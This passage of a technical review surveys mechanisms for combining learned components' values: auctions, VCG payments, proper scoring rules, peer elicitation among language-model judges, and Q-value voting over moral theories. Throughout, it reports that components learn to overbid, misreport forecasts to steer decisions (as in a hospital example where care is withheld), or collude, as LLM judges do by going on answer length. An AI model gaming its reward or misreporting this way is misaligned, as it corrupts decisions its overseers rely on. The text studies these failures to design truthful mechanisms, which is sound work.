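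Suppose three policies have control gains of 10, 6 and 2, ρ is 0.5, and the winner-pays bids are whole numbers from 0 to 24. The first theorem shows that the policy with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium where the policies do not randomize, provided that the largest possible penalty exceeds the largest gain and the largest gain exceeds the next by more than ρ. Both conditions hold here, since the largest penalty is 0.5 × 24 = 12 and the top two gains differ by 4. If the policy with a gain of 6 were winning, its bid could not be above 12, or its penalty would exceed its gain. The policy with a gain of 10 could then bid 13, incur a penalty of 6.5 and net 3.5, so the original bids would not be an equilibrium.

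The bidding that Shabadi and Mallik describe as truthful is truthful only in a weak sense. In one equilibrium, the two leading policies bid 12 and 11, though a bid that matched the first policy's gain would be 20. The auction selects the right policy, but the bids do not show how much more urgent its objective is.

The second theorem concerns the all-pay rule with at least three policies, when the two largest gains are distinct and above all the others. No equilibrium exists without randomization, because a policy certain to lose would bid zero, and the winner would then lower its own bid. In the unique equilibrium, the policy with a gain of 10 bids a random amount between 0 and 12. The policy with a gain of 6 bids zero with probability 0.4 and otherwise bids a random amount in the same range. The third always bids zero. The leading policy wins whenever its main rival bids zero and half the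 time when it does not, so its chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the less urgent of the two main objectives takes control in three rounds out of ten. In general, the leading policy's chance of winning is 1 minus the second-largest gain divided by twice the largest.

Shabadi and Mallik ran experiments on the cat shelter, modelled as a 30 × 30 grid with eight moving cats, and on two Atari games, Assault and Air Raid, in which each enemy ship had its own policy. The score in the shelter was the number of cats fed minus the number that left hungry. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the auctions with a single PPO policy for all the objectives and with deep W-learning, in which a second network estimates how urgently each policy needs control. The table gives averages over ten training runs.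 For the single policy in the shelter, it gives the result from the best of three reward designs.

| | Cat shelter | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single policy | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The auctions performed best in every environment, but payments do not explain the whole difference. In Assault, most bids were zero, so the system was mostly choosing a policy at random. The random choice did no harm because the targets never expire, and it suggests that the gain there came from dividing the task, which made it easier to work out which of each policy's actions had earned a reward.

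The clearer test of payments is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the penalty in the cat shelter, all the policies overbid and performance suffered. Unlike Wu and colleagues' simulated annotators, these policies had no instructions to search for a profitable misreport. Training should reward exaggeration when components learn their bids as actions, each is trained on its own objective, and a higher bid can win control without a penalty. All three conditions held here. The result comes from one environment, but it is direct evidence that components can learn to overbid on their own.

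### Setting the price

The same ablation showed that too large a penalty also reduces performance, because policies stop bidding. Under the winner-pays rule, any winning bid above zero incurs a penalty of at least ρ, so a policy whose control gain is less than ρ has no reason to bid. If every gain is below ρ, every policy bids zero and the system reverts to a random draw. As the penalty rises, the policies with the smallest gains stop bidding first, even if there are many of them and their gains would add up.

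If the penalty is too small, policies with less urgent objectives can also make the highest allowed bid, so bids no longer separate urgent objectives from less urgent ones. In the main cat shelter experiments, the largest bid was 6 and ρ was 0.1, so a policy's penalty never exceeded 0.6 per auction. Feeding a cat added 50 to the reward, and letting one leave hungry subtracted 50. These settings do not meet the first theorem's condition when a cat is about to leave. Two policies in that position would both bid 6, and chance would decide between them. The auction still scored well, so it can work outside the theorem's conditions, but the theorem does not explain why. In Air Raid, where new enemies kept arriving, the policies made the highest bid more often than in the other environments.

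The right penalty depends on the control gains, which the designer does not know in advance and which change as the policies learn. A second-price auction avoids this problem because the other bids set the price.

Even with a well-chosen penalty, the auction compares objectives one at a time. Suppose one cat is alone in a corner and its policy has a control gain of 10, while five cats are in the opposite corner and their policies have gains of 4 each. The single cat wins by 10 to 4, although the group's gains total 20. Each policy in the group may bid even less than 4, because it also benefits if a neighbour wins and takes the robot in the same direction. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that an urgent minority can defeat a larger total, and suggest taking account of the urgency of groups, perhaps through majority voting. The VCG mechanism would add up the group's values and send the robot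 to the five cats, but the five policies could then inflate their reports together.

### Bids that assume future control

The remaining difficulty is what a truthful report should contain when the system makes a series of decisions. Ng and colleagues show that VCG payments do not correct the illusion of control, in which a component values each action as if that component would also make every later choice. They also show that this error can create a new incentive to lie.

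In their example, a factory can make one unit of a product in each of two periods, and a unit spoils if nobody uses it at once. Three components, L, M and N, value a single unit at 100, 80 and 60. L and M are at the factory, but N will not arrive until the second period. The best plan gives one unit each to L and M, for a total value of 180.

In the first period, each component reports Q-values that assume it will choose the action in the second period. L reports 100 for every action, because its Q-values assume it will get the second unit if it doesn't get the first. M reports 80 for every action and N reports 60. All three actions total 240, so the system picks one at random. One time in three, it assigns the first unit to N, which is not there to use it. L then gets the second unit, M gets nothing, and the total value is 100.

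M can do better by lying. Suppose it reports 81 for receiving the first unit itself, 80 for giving it to L and 0 for giving it to N. Exaggerating by one point is enough to break the tie in M's favour. The payment should deter this, but it is zero because L and N have both reported that they do not care who gets the first unit, and those reports are wrong about the future. M ends up with 80, whereas truthful reports would have given it 80, 20 or 0, depending on the random choice.

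Ng and colleagues propose that each component should instead report the value it will receive, given the mechanism's later choices, minus its later payments. For the first period, L reports 100 if it gets the unit, 40 if M does and 20 if N does. M reports 20, 80 and 0 for the same three actions, and N reports 0 for all of them. The totals are 120, 120 and 20, so the system never wastes the first unit. After payments, L ends up with 40 and M with 20, whichever goes first.

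Truthful reporting is then each component's best choice if the others also report truthfully, which is a weaker guarantee than VCG gives for a single decision. The guarantee also assumes that every component has an accurate model of the environment and of what the others will report. In practice, components have to estimate both from experience, and a truthful report based on a poor estimate can still lead the system to a bad decision.

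Components must also agree on which payments to subtract from the values they report. In another of Ng and colleagues' examples, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel with a treasure at the far end, and only one can enter. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But if the first agent predicts this payment and subtracts it in advance, it reports only 10. The second agent then enters and pays 10, even though it values the treasure less. This happens because the agents define value differently, not because either exaggerates, and it could easily happen when different programmers write the components.

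## The view that reports should be scored for accuracy

Besides charging a component for changing the decision, a designer can compare its report with what happens afterwards. If A reports that left is worth 10 and the system goes left, the designer can check that forecast against the reward A receives. The designer can subtract a penalty for the error from A's training reward, or give A less influence over later decisions. The auctions in which a winning hypothesis pays the reward it promised rely on the same kind of check.

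Unlike the median, a penalty for error also gives training a reason to bring an inflated report back down.

### Proper scoring rules

Some measures of error reward exaggeration. Suppose a component believes that an event has a probability of 0.7. It reports a number *r*, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, the component expects to lose

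0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r* = 0.7 − 0.4*r*,

which is lowest when *r* is 1. The truthful report costs 0.42 on average and the extreme one only 0.3. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected loss is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when *r* is exactly 0.7.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The squared loss, also called the Brier or quadratic score, is strictly proper. So is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

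The same distinction applies to values. A component minimizes its expected squared loss by reporting the mean, and its expected absolute loss by reporting the median. If an action yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, its mean reward is 6, but a component that minimizes expected absolute loss will report 10.

Q-values are harder to check than forecasts of single events because they predict all future reward. Q-learning tests a component's estimate partly against its own estimate for the next state. If a component inflates all its values by 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value used for the test also rises by 9, so each check shows an error of only 1. Waiting to compare the estimate with the rewards that accumulate would show the full error of 10.

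### Weights that follow past accuracy

Ensembles can use scores to decide which components to trust. In the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method for predicting a series of yes-or-no events, every component starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm predicts whichever outcome has more weight. It then multiplies each component's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the learning rate η is a constant below one half. If the components are honest, the algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice that of the best component. A version that randomizes its predictions does about as well as the best component.

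In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) studied components that instead choose their reports to maximize their expected weight. Their example was pollsters rated by the website FiveThirtyEight, which relied mainly on absolute error. Under this measure, a component reports 0 if its belief is below one half and 1 if it is above. If one component believes 0.49 and another believes 1, their average belief is 0.745, which favours "yes", but they report 0 and 1, which average to 0.5 and favour neither answer.

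They prove that a weight update rewards truthful reports if and only if the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. The standard update with squared loss therefore rewards truthful reports. Unlike VCG payments, it also resists collusion, as long as a group aims only to maximize its total weight. Each member's weight depends only on its own report and the outcome, so the expected total is highest when every member reports truthfully.

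The difficulty arises when the designer wants to minimize absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that the standard update can then lose four times as much as the best component would have lost by reporting its true beliefs. In their example, one component always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the algorithm is wrong every time. Each component is wrong half the time, but its true belief on those occasions was close to one half, so if it had reported its beliefs, its loss would have been only about a quarter of the algorithm's.

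Their alternative updates weights with the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the report. The score is strictly proper, and the algorithm's long-run loss is at most 2 + √2 (about 3.41) times the best component's. A randomized algorithm with the Brier score lowers the limit to 2.62. Under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can match the best component in the long run when components are strategic and the loss is absolute, whether or not the algorithm makes them truthful.

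### From weight to share of influence

A component's influence depends on its share of the total weight. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues show that a proper score does not ensure honest reports if components care about their shares. Suppose three components have equal weights, η is 0.5 and the loss is squared. Two components report 0, and the third believes 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so extra weight adds more to the third component's share than it would if the event did not happen. Its best report is therefore about 0.53 rather than 0.5.

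Their solution, the weighted-score update, works like a bet. Each component stakes a fraction η of its share and wins or loses according to how its loss compares with the average:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

The average is weighted by the components' current shares, so the new shares always add up to 1 without rescaling. If the event happens in the example, a truthful third component has a loss of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.75, and its share rises from 0.33 to 0.42. With the others' reports fixed, its new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so minimizing its expected loss also maximizes its expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) identifies this linearity as a simple way to make an update rule truthful.

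Freeman and colleagues measure performance by regret, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single component. With *K* components, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the regret of their update is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). Up to a constant factor, this bound is the best possible for losses in general, even with honest components. For ten components and 100,000 rounds, it is less than 0.01 per round.

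The guarantee is much weaker if the algorithm receives only the chosen component's report in each round. It must then sometimes choose at random to keep testing all the components. The limit becomes 2(4*T*)^(2/3)(*K* ln *K*)^(1/3), or about 0.31 per round in the same example.

The researchers also ran their algorithms on forecasts people had submitted to FiveThirtyEight for two seasons of American football. The weighted-score update performed almost identically to its non-truthful counterpart, and the partial-information version was only slightly worse than the standard method. But every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiment measures how much performance the truthful updates lose when reports stay the same. It doesn't test whether those updates change what people report.

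### Components that plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' proof assumes that a component maximizes only its chance of being chosen in the next round. A component that optimizes over more rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in their examples are tiny.

The incentive to exaggerate is much stronger when a single prize goes to the forecaster with the best final record. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues describe three people forecasting one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing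 predictions. A designer who keeps only the model with the best test score creates the same incentive, provided that training rewards the models for being kept.

Frongillo and colleagues show that a common algorithm nearly solves the problem. It selects each forecaster with a probability proportional to the exponential of η times its total quadratic score. When η is small, one forecast hardly changes the total weight, so a forecaster's chance of selection is nearly linear in its score. For any η below one quarter, a report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. With η at 0.01, a forecaster has no reason to report a value more than 0.04 from its belief. Regret relative to the forecasters' true beliefs still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

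*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removed the remaining error. Before each choice, its algorithm holds a lottery for every past round. Each lottery draws one component at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round. The algorithm then follows the component with the fewest points. A component's forecast affects a lottery only if that component is drawn, and then no rival can receive a point, so the component gains nothing by betting on outcomes that hurt its rivals. Its best plan is to minimize its expected loss in every round, whichever future round it is optimizing for.

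The lotteries waste information because each uses only one component's loss. The regret limit grows with the square root of the number of components instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. For 100 components, the factor is 10 instead of about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that some such increase is unavoidable but have not proved it.

Their proof also requires each component to treat the outcome and the other reports in one round as unrelated to those in the next. This is plausible for football games but not for the rabbit on its grid, where each move determines what the components have to forecast next.

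### Forecasts that nobody tests

A football game takes place whatever the forecasters report. But when forecasts determine which action the system takes, the system observes only the result of that action, not what the other actions would have led to.

Scoring only the forecast for the chosen action lets a component misreport the other actions without penalty. Suppose A's true values for left, middle and right are 10, 6 and 0, B truthfully reports 0, 7 and 8, and the system takes the action with the highest total. If A is also truthful, middle wins with 13, though A would gain 4 if left won instead. Now suppose the designer subtracts the squared error of A's forecast for the chosen action from A's reward. To make left win by inflating its value, A would have to report more than 13, so its error would be above 3 and its penalty above 9, which outweighs the gain. But A can instead report 10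 for left and 2 for middle. Left then wins by 10 to 9, and A's penalty is zero because its forecast for left is exactly right.

A misreports here because its objective favors left. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a forecaster can have a reason to misreport even when it is rewarded only for its score. Their theorem covers symmetric scoring rules, which treat all actions and outcomes alike, so the designer need not specify how good each outcome is. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no such rule can make honest forecasts optimal for a single forecaster.

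*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats their example. One action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for the first action and an honest 0.25 for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is −0.56. The score is higher because the second action's outcome is more predictable, even though it is less likely to be good.

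In Hudson's hospital example, a type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Death without care is easier to predict than survival with it, so a forecaster can improve its score by reporting that care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital then withholds care, and the forecast of a 90 per cent risk without care proves accurate.

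One remedy is to take every action with some probability and divide the score by that probability. If an action is taken 1 per cent of the time, its score is multiplied by 100 when it occurs, so the forecaster cannot avoid being tested by making the action unlikely. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used strictly proper rules for decisions to train simulated agents that held different pieces of information. But the designer must be willing to take terrible actions occasionally, and the rarer they are, the more training data the method needs. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, including compensation rules and outcomes that can be observed before the decision.

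### Making predictors compete

Hudson responds to the 2010 theorem by using at least two predictors and scoring each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action no longer helps a predictor, because it makes the other predictors' forecasts more accurate too.

Suppose each predictor's reward is its log score minus its rival's, and both report 0.2 for the better action in Othman and Sandholm's example and 0.25 for the worse one. The decision-maker takes the worse action, and both rewards are zero because the reports match. If one predictor switches to its honest estimate of 0.5 for the better action, the decision-maker takes that action instead. The honest predictor then expects a log score of −0.69 against its rival's −0.92, for a reward of about 0.22. The decision rule uses the most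 favourable forecast for each action, so a predictor can't make an action look worse to the decision-maker while another reports it honestly. Overstating a bad action also fails, because the decision-maker then takes that action and a more accurate rival scores higher.

Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium under this rule. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the incentive. Honesty about actions not taken is only weakly optimal, meaning that lying about them brings no benefit but may bring no penalty either. Choosing actions partly at random can make honesty strictly better for more actions, and the decision-maker can limit the random choice to acceptable actions.

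The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson relaxed this assumption in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using random variation within one neural network to produce two slightly different predictions. Training on the zero-sum score improved accuracy across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. A network trained on its own accuracy became better at predicting the outcomes of chosen actions but worse at predicting the rest, and the decision-maker's results levelled off earlier. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the forecast's effect on the decision, so the experiment shows that gradient training will exploit that effect when the signal passes through it, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

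The argument also requires that the predictors receive no reward from the decision beyond their scores. If A still receives 10 when the system goes left, a zero-sum score does not cancel that reward. A designer could instead train two separate predictors of A's reward, reward them only for outperforming each other, and use their forecasts in place of A's report.

### Scoring without an outcome

Sometimes there is no known outcome to score reports against, for instance when several language models judge whether an answer is correct and nobody has the answer key. Rewarding the models for agreement is risky, because they can all agree by marking every answer correct.

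Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that gives this strategy no reward. One model generates answers, and several others mark each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, the system splits the questions into two halves and counts the four possible combinations of marks in a two-by-two table for each half. It then calculates each table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. A judge's reward from the pair is the product of the two determinants.

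If two judges mark the same two answers correct and the other two incorrect in each half, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the reward is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge marks everything correct, each table has an empty row, so both determinants and the reward are zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that truthful marking maximizes a judge's expected reward whatever strategies the other judges use. They assume that the questions are statistically alike, that each judge uses the same strategy on every question, and that the judges' private assessments are independent conditional on the true answer.

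Even then, truthful marks and their exact reverse receive the same score. If one judge swaps "correct" and "incorrect" throughout, both determinants become −4 and their product is still 16. If all the judges swap, the determinants don't change, so every judge earns the same reward as before, but the majority vote is reversed. Chen and colleagues avoid this by starting from a policy close to the truth and keeping later updates near it, so their proof that the judges converge on truthful marking holds only near that starting policy.

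Coordination between judges is a more serious problem because it violates the independence assumption. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two honest judges agree 80 per cent of the time, equally often on "correct" and "incorrect". The determinant of their table of proportions is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If both judges mark the longer half of the answers correct, they always agree and the determinant rises to 0.25. The expected reward depends on the square of the determinant, so judges who go by length can expect almost three times the reward of honest judges. Models trained on similar text could share a habit like this without communicating.

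In tests with three judges of about seven billion parameters each, the majority vote was 71 per cent accurate with the method on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60 per cent for the best alternative. On the harder GPQA, the method's majority vote was 22.5 per cent accurate, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The weakest judge on MMLU improved from 42 to 69 per cent and the strongest from 63 to 68, so the benefit may come largely from weaker models moving towards better ones. None of the judges had a separate incentive to misreport, so the tests did not measure how well the method resists strategic exaggeration.

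## The view that values should be read from components rather than reported by them

Medians, payments and scoring rules are all designed for components that choose their reports, and are meant to make the truthful report the best choice. Designers have few other options with human voters, because nobody can look up how much a voter values each candidate. But a designer can train a learned component only to predict its own future reward, and then copy that prediction directly into the combination rule.

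On this view, strategic exaggeration comes from having components report their values, which designers can avoid. If the system instead reads each component's learned estimate directly, and training adjusts that estimate only to reduce its error, the conditions for learning to exaggerate do not hold. The combination rule then doesn't need to be strategyproof, since no component chooses what to report.

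### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a simple design of this kind. Each subagent has its own reward function and learning process, and sends a central arbitrator its Q-values for every possible action. The arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the subagents only recommended actions, the arbitrator would have no way to detect when a subagent's second choice was almost as good as its first.

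The design works well only if the subagents learn by Sarsa, which avoids the illusion of control, and not by Q-learning. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, sets out the two standard methods side by side. Suppose the system takes an action in state *s*, a component receives the reward *r*, and the system arrives in state *s*′. Q-learning moves the component's estimate for that action towards

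*r* + γ × (the component's highest Q-value in *s*′),

while Sarsa moves it towards

*r* + γ × (the component's Q-value for the action the system takes in *s*′).

The components' Sarsa targets sum to the total reward plus γ times the total Q-value of the next action, which is the target for a single Sarsa learner that receives all the rewards. If the components share a learning rate and a discount factor, adding their Q-values therefore gives the same result as training that single learner. Russell and Zimdars show that the system then reaches a globally optimal policy. Q-learning targets don't add up in this way, because each component may take its maximum at a different action.

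For example, suppose that before A and B choose between left, middle and right, the system can take an exit worth 7.5 to each of them. A's values for the three actions are still 10, 6 and 0, and B's are 0, 7 and 8. With Q-learning and no discounting, A values continuing at 10 and B at 8. Their total of 18 is more than the exit's 15, so the system continues, takes the middle action and earns only 13. With Sarsa, A and B learn that continuing leads to the middle action, so they value continuing at 6 and 7, and the system takes the exit. Under Q-learning, both components overestimate the value of continuing, and each gets less than the 7.5 it would have received from the exit.

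Sarsa corrects its estimate of an action's value only when the system takes that action. Overestimates tend to get corrected because they make the system more likely to try the action, but an underestimate can persist if the system never tries it. Designers therefore usually make the system act at random some of the time during training.

### Moral theories as components

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) compared components that choose their votes with components whose votes the system computes from their Q-values. Each component represents a moral theory with a reward function, which they call its choice-worthiness, and a credence, the designer's degree of belief in the theory. The credences add up to 1.

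The test environments are small grids based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. The agent can divert the trolley by standing on a switch when it reaches a fork, and in some versions it can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and ranks pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley. The number of people in the trolley's path, *X*, varies between 1 and 10.

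| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert, hitting 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert, hitting 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert, hitting 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing, hitting *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
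| | Trigger a mass disaster | −300 | −10 |

Weighting each theory's values by its credence and adding them up gives a result that depends on arbitrary units. In the classic problem with equal credences, diverting the trolley has the higher sum when *X* is above 2. If the deontological value of diverting were −10 instead of −1, *X* would have to be above 11, even though the theory would still rank the outcomes the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that no fact determines which of these scales is correct. They propose that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and independent of its units.

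They rejected random draws partly because a draw at every step gives even the least credible theory repeated chances to take control. A theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of winning at least one of 1,000 draws, and a single win might be enough to cause a disaster.

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has a subagent that learns how to vote. All the subagents start an episode with the same budget. At each step:

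1. Each subagent submits a number for every action, positive to support it or negative to oppose it.
2. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
3. The system deducts the cost of each subagent's votes, which is the sum of their absolute sizes, from its budget.
4. If a subagent's votes cost more than it has left, the system scales them down to fit, and the subagent has no influence for the rest of the episode.

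The subagents are separate neural networks, and PPO trains each one to maximize total choice-worthiness under its own theory. A vote is therefore a learned action that earns reward by changing the decision, so all three conditions for learning to exaggerate hold. The budget limits the total size of a subagent's votes, but the votes need not reflect how much more choice-worthy one action is than another under its theory.

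Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving larger budgets to theories with more credence, but found that the result could depend on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote uses up the square of its size. Deontology can cast a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, and loses to utilitarianism's √0.6, or 0.77. If one then splits deontology into two kinds, each with a credence of 0.2 and the same favourite action, their two votes of √0.2 add up to 0.89 and they win. With equal budgets and votes weighted by credence, splitting a theory this way makes no difference.

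### Variance voting

In variance voting, the components only learn Q-values, and a formula turns these into votes. Write *k* for the number of actions and μᵢ(*s*) for the average of theory *i*'s Q-values over all the actions in state *s*. The system first measures how widely the theory's values typically vary:

σᵢ² = average over the states visited of (1/*k*) Σₐ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*))²

Theory *i*'s vote for action *a* is then

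(*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if the theory is indifferent between all actions. The system multiplies each vote by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so its votes stay practically the same.

Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voting produces the same votes as variance voting if a subagent may only shift and rescale its true Q-values, its votes use up budget equal to the sum of their squares, and the sequence of states is fixed. Subtracting the average minimizes the budget used without affecting the outcome, and using the entire budget then means dividing by σᵢ.

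The components learn by Sarsa, for the reason Russell and Zimdars gave. In another trolley problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can reach the large man. The lie is morally neutral under utilitarianism and mildly wrong under deontology. When the components used Q-learning, the agent often lied and then left the man alone, which neither theory recommends. The utilitarian component had valued the lie too highly because of the illusion of control, and it then lost the vote on pushing. With Sarsa this happened only rarely, and small instabilities in training caused those cases.

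### Stakes and compromise

In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, regardless of *X*, the number of people in the trolley's path. Each subagent had only one decision to vote on, so it had no reason to save any of its budget, whether *X* was 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the subagents did not know the second *X* in advance, they saved votes if the first problem had low stakes. Voting on the first problem now left less budget for the second, which discouraged high votes much as a designer's penalty discourages high bids. The outcome therefore became somewhat sensitive to *X*.

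Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with a single decision. A simplified one-step version of the problem shows why. If *X* is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The utilitarian vote for diverting the trolley is (*X* − 1)/5.2, and the deontological vote against it is always 1. With two people in the way, utilitarianism needs a credence of about 84 per cent to win, but with ten it needs only 37 per cent. The votes reflect the stakes because σ is an average over many situations. If the system normalized each decision separately, every vote would be 1 or −1 and the stakes would make no difference.

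The double trolley problem tests for compromise. Diverting the trolley is not the first choice of either utilitarianism or deontology, but it saves most of the people without pushing anyone. Nash voting practically never chose it. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55 and its subagent puts all its votes on pushing the man. The deontological subagent can take 0.45 off that total, add 0.45 to another action's total, or divide its votes between the two, and pushing still wins. The utilitarian subagent therefore has no reason to accept less than its first choice.

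Variance voting often chose the compromise. In the one-step version with five people in the way, it diverted the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism was between about 31 and 80 per cent. With ten people, the lower limit dropped to about 14 per cent.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting failed to compromise partly because each subagent knew which opponent it faced. To test this, they trained two subagents that each received a random role in every episode and could not see the other's role. The roles were utilitarianism, deontology and an artificial "altered deontology", which assigned −1 to pushing, −4 to diverting and 0 to doing nothing. When they later tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the system sometimes compromised by diverting the trolley, because hiding the opponent's identity had made tactical voting harder. It still compromised much less reliably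 than variance voting did.

These results are qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and plotted which action it chose for different credences and values of *X*. Several Nash voting runs never stabilized, including the one with hidden opponents, and for these they chose the plot that seemed to them closest to an equilibrium. Deducting the square of each vote from the budget, which economists generally prefer, made training even less stable. They also warn, without testing it, that a subagent might learn to create high-stakes situations for a rival so that the rival uses up its budget.

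### Setting the scale

Even an accurate Q-value is expressed in the units of its component's reward function, and a person has to choose those units. A programmer who wanted one module to dominate the others could therefore exaggerate its rewards, and better prediction would not correct the exaggeration.

Arrow's theorem, which Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied to modular reinforcement learning, explains why no combination rule fully solves this problem. Suppose a rule must ignore the units and zero point of each component's values, and its choice between two actions must not depend on a third. To choose between left and middle, it can use only each component's values for those two actions. It must treat A's values of 10 and 6 the same as 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, so it can use only the fact that A prefers left. In effect, the rule combines rankings, so with three or more options it cannot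 always respect unanimous preferences unless one component always decides.

The designer therefore has to give something up. Adding Q-values makes the choice depend on their units. Variance voting ignores units and respects unanimous preferences, so it must sometimes let a third action affect the choice between two others. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can choose one action even when every theory prefers another, but they have no proof.

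Simpkins and Isbell give up the ban on dictatorship by adding an arbitrator, Arbi-Q, that chooses at each step which component will control the rabbit. Arbi-Q learns from its own reward function, which gives it 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the wolf catches the rabbit, and 0.5 on every other step. Multiplying the wolf component's rewards by ten lowered the score when the system added the components' Q-values, but not when Arbi-Q chose, because Arbi-Q never compares those Q-values with each other. When the components' reward scales matched, the two methods scored about the same.

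The designer still has to decide how much a meal is worth compared with safety, but does so openly in the arbitrator's reward function. The arbitrator may also need to track the rabbit, the food and the wolf together, which would bring back most of the complexity that the components were meant to remove. Like other rules that give one component full control, this approach can miss compromises.

### An option that nobody wants

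In the doomsday problem, triggering the disaster is the worst option under both theories, and the agent never does it. Yet when Ecoffet and Lehman added this option to the classic trolley problem, the agent using variance voting did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

This happens because, in the one-step version, the new option multiplies utilitarianism's σ by about 54, from 2.6 to 140, but deontology's by only about 9. Most of utilitarianism's voting power now goes against the disaster, which leaves little for the choice of whether to divert the trolley. With ten people in the way, the credence utilitarianism needs for the trolley to be diverted rises from 37 to 78 per cent. Nash voting did not have this problem, because its subagents had no reason to use votes on an option that could not win.

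The same calculation shows that variance voting would be easy to manipulate if components chose their reports. Suppose the utilitarian component valued the disaster at −11 instead of −300. It would still rank the disaster last, but σ would fall to about 4.3. With ten people in the way, a credence of only 10 per cent would then be enough to divert the trolley. The component would gain influence on every other decision by understating how bad an irrelevant option is. Variance voting avoids this only as long as training makes the Q-values accurate and nobody adjusts the reward functions to exploit this weakness.

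Removing options that every theory rejects would work in this example, but not in general. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favoured the disaster would bring that option back, even if the theory had hardly any credence.

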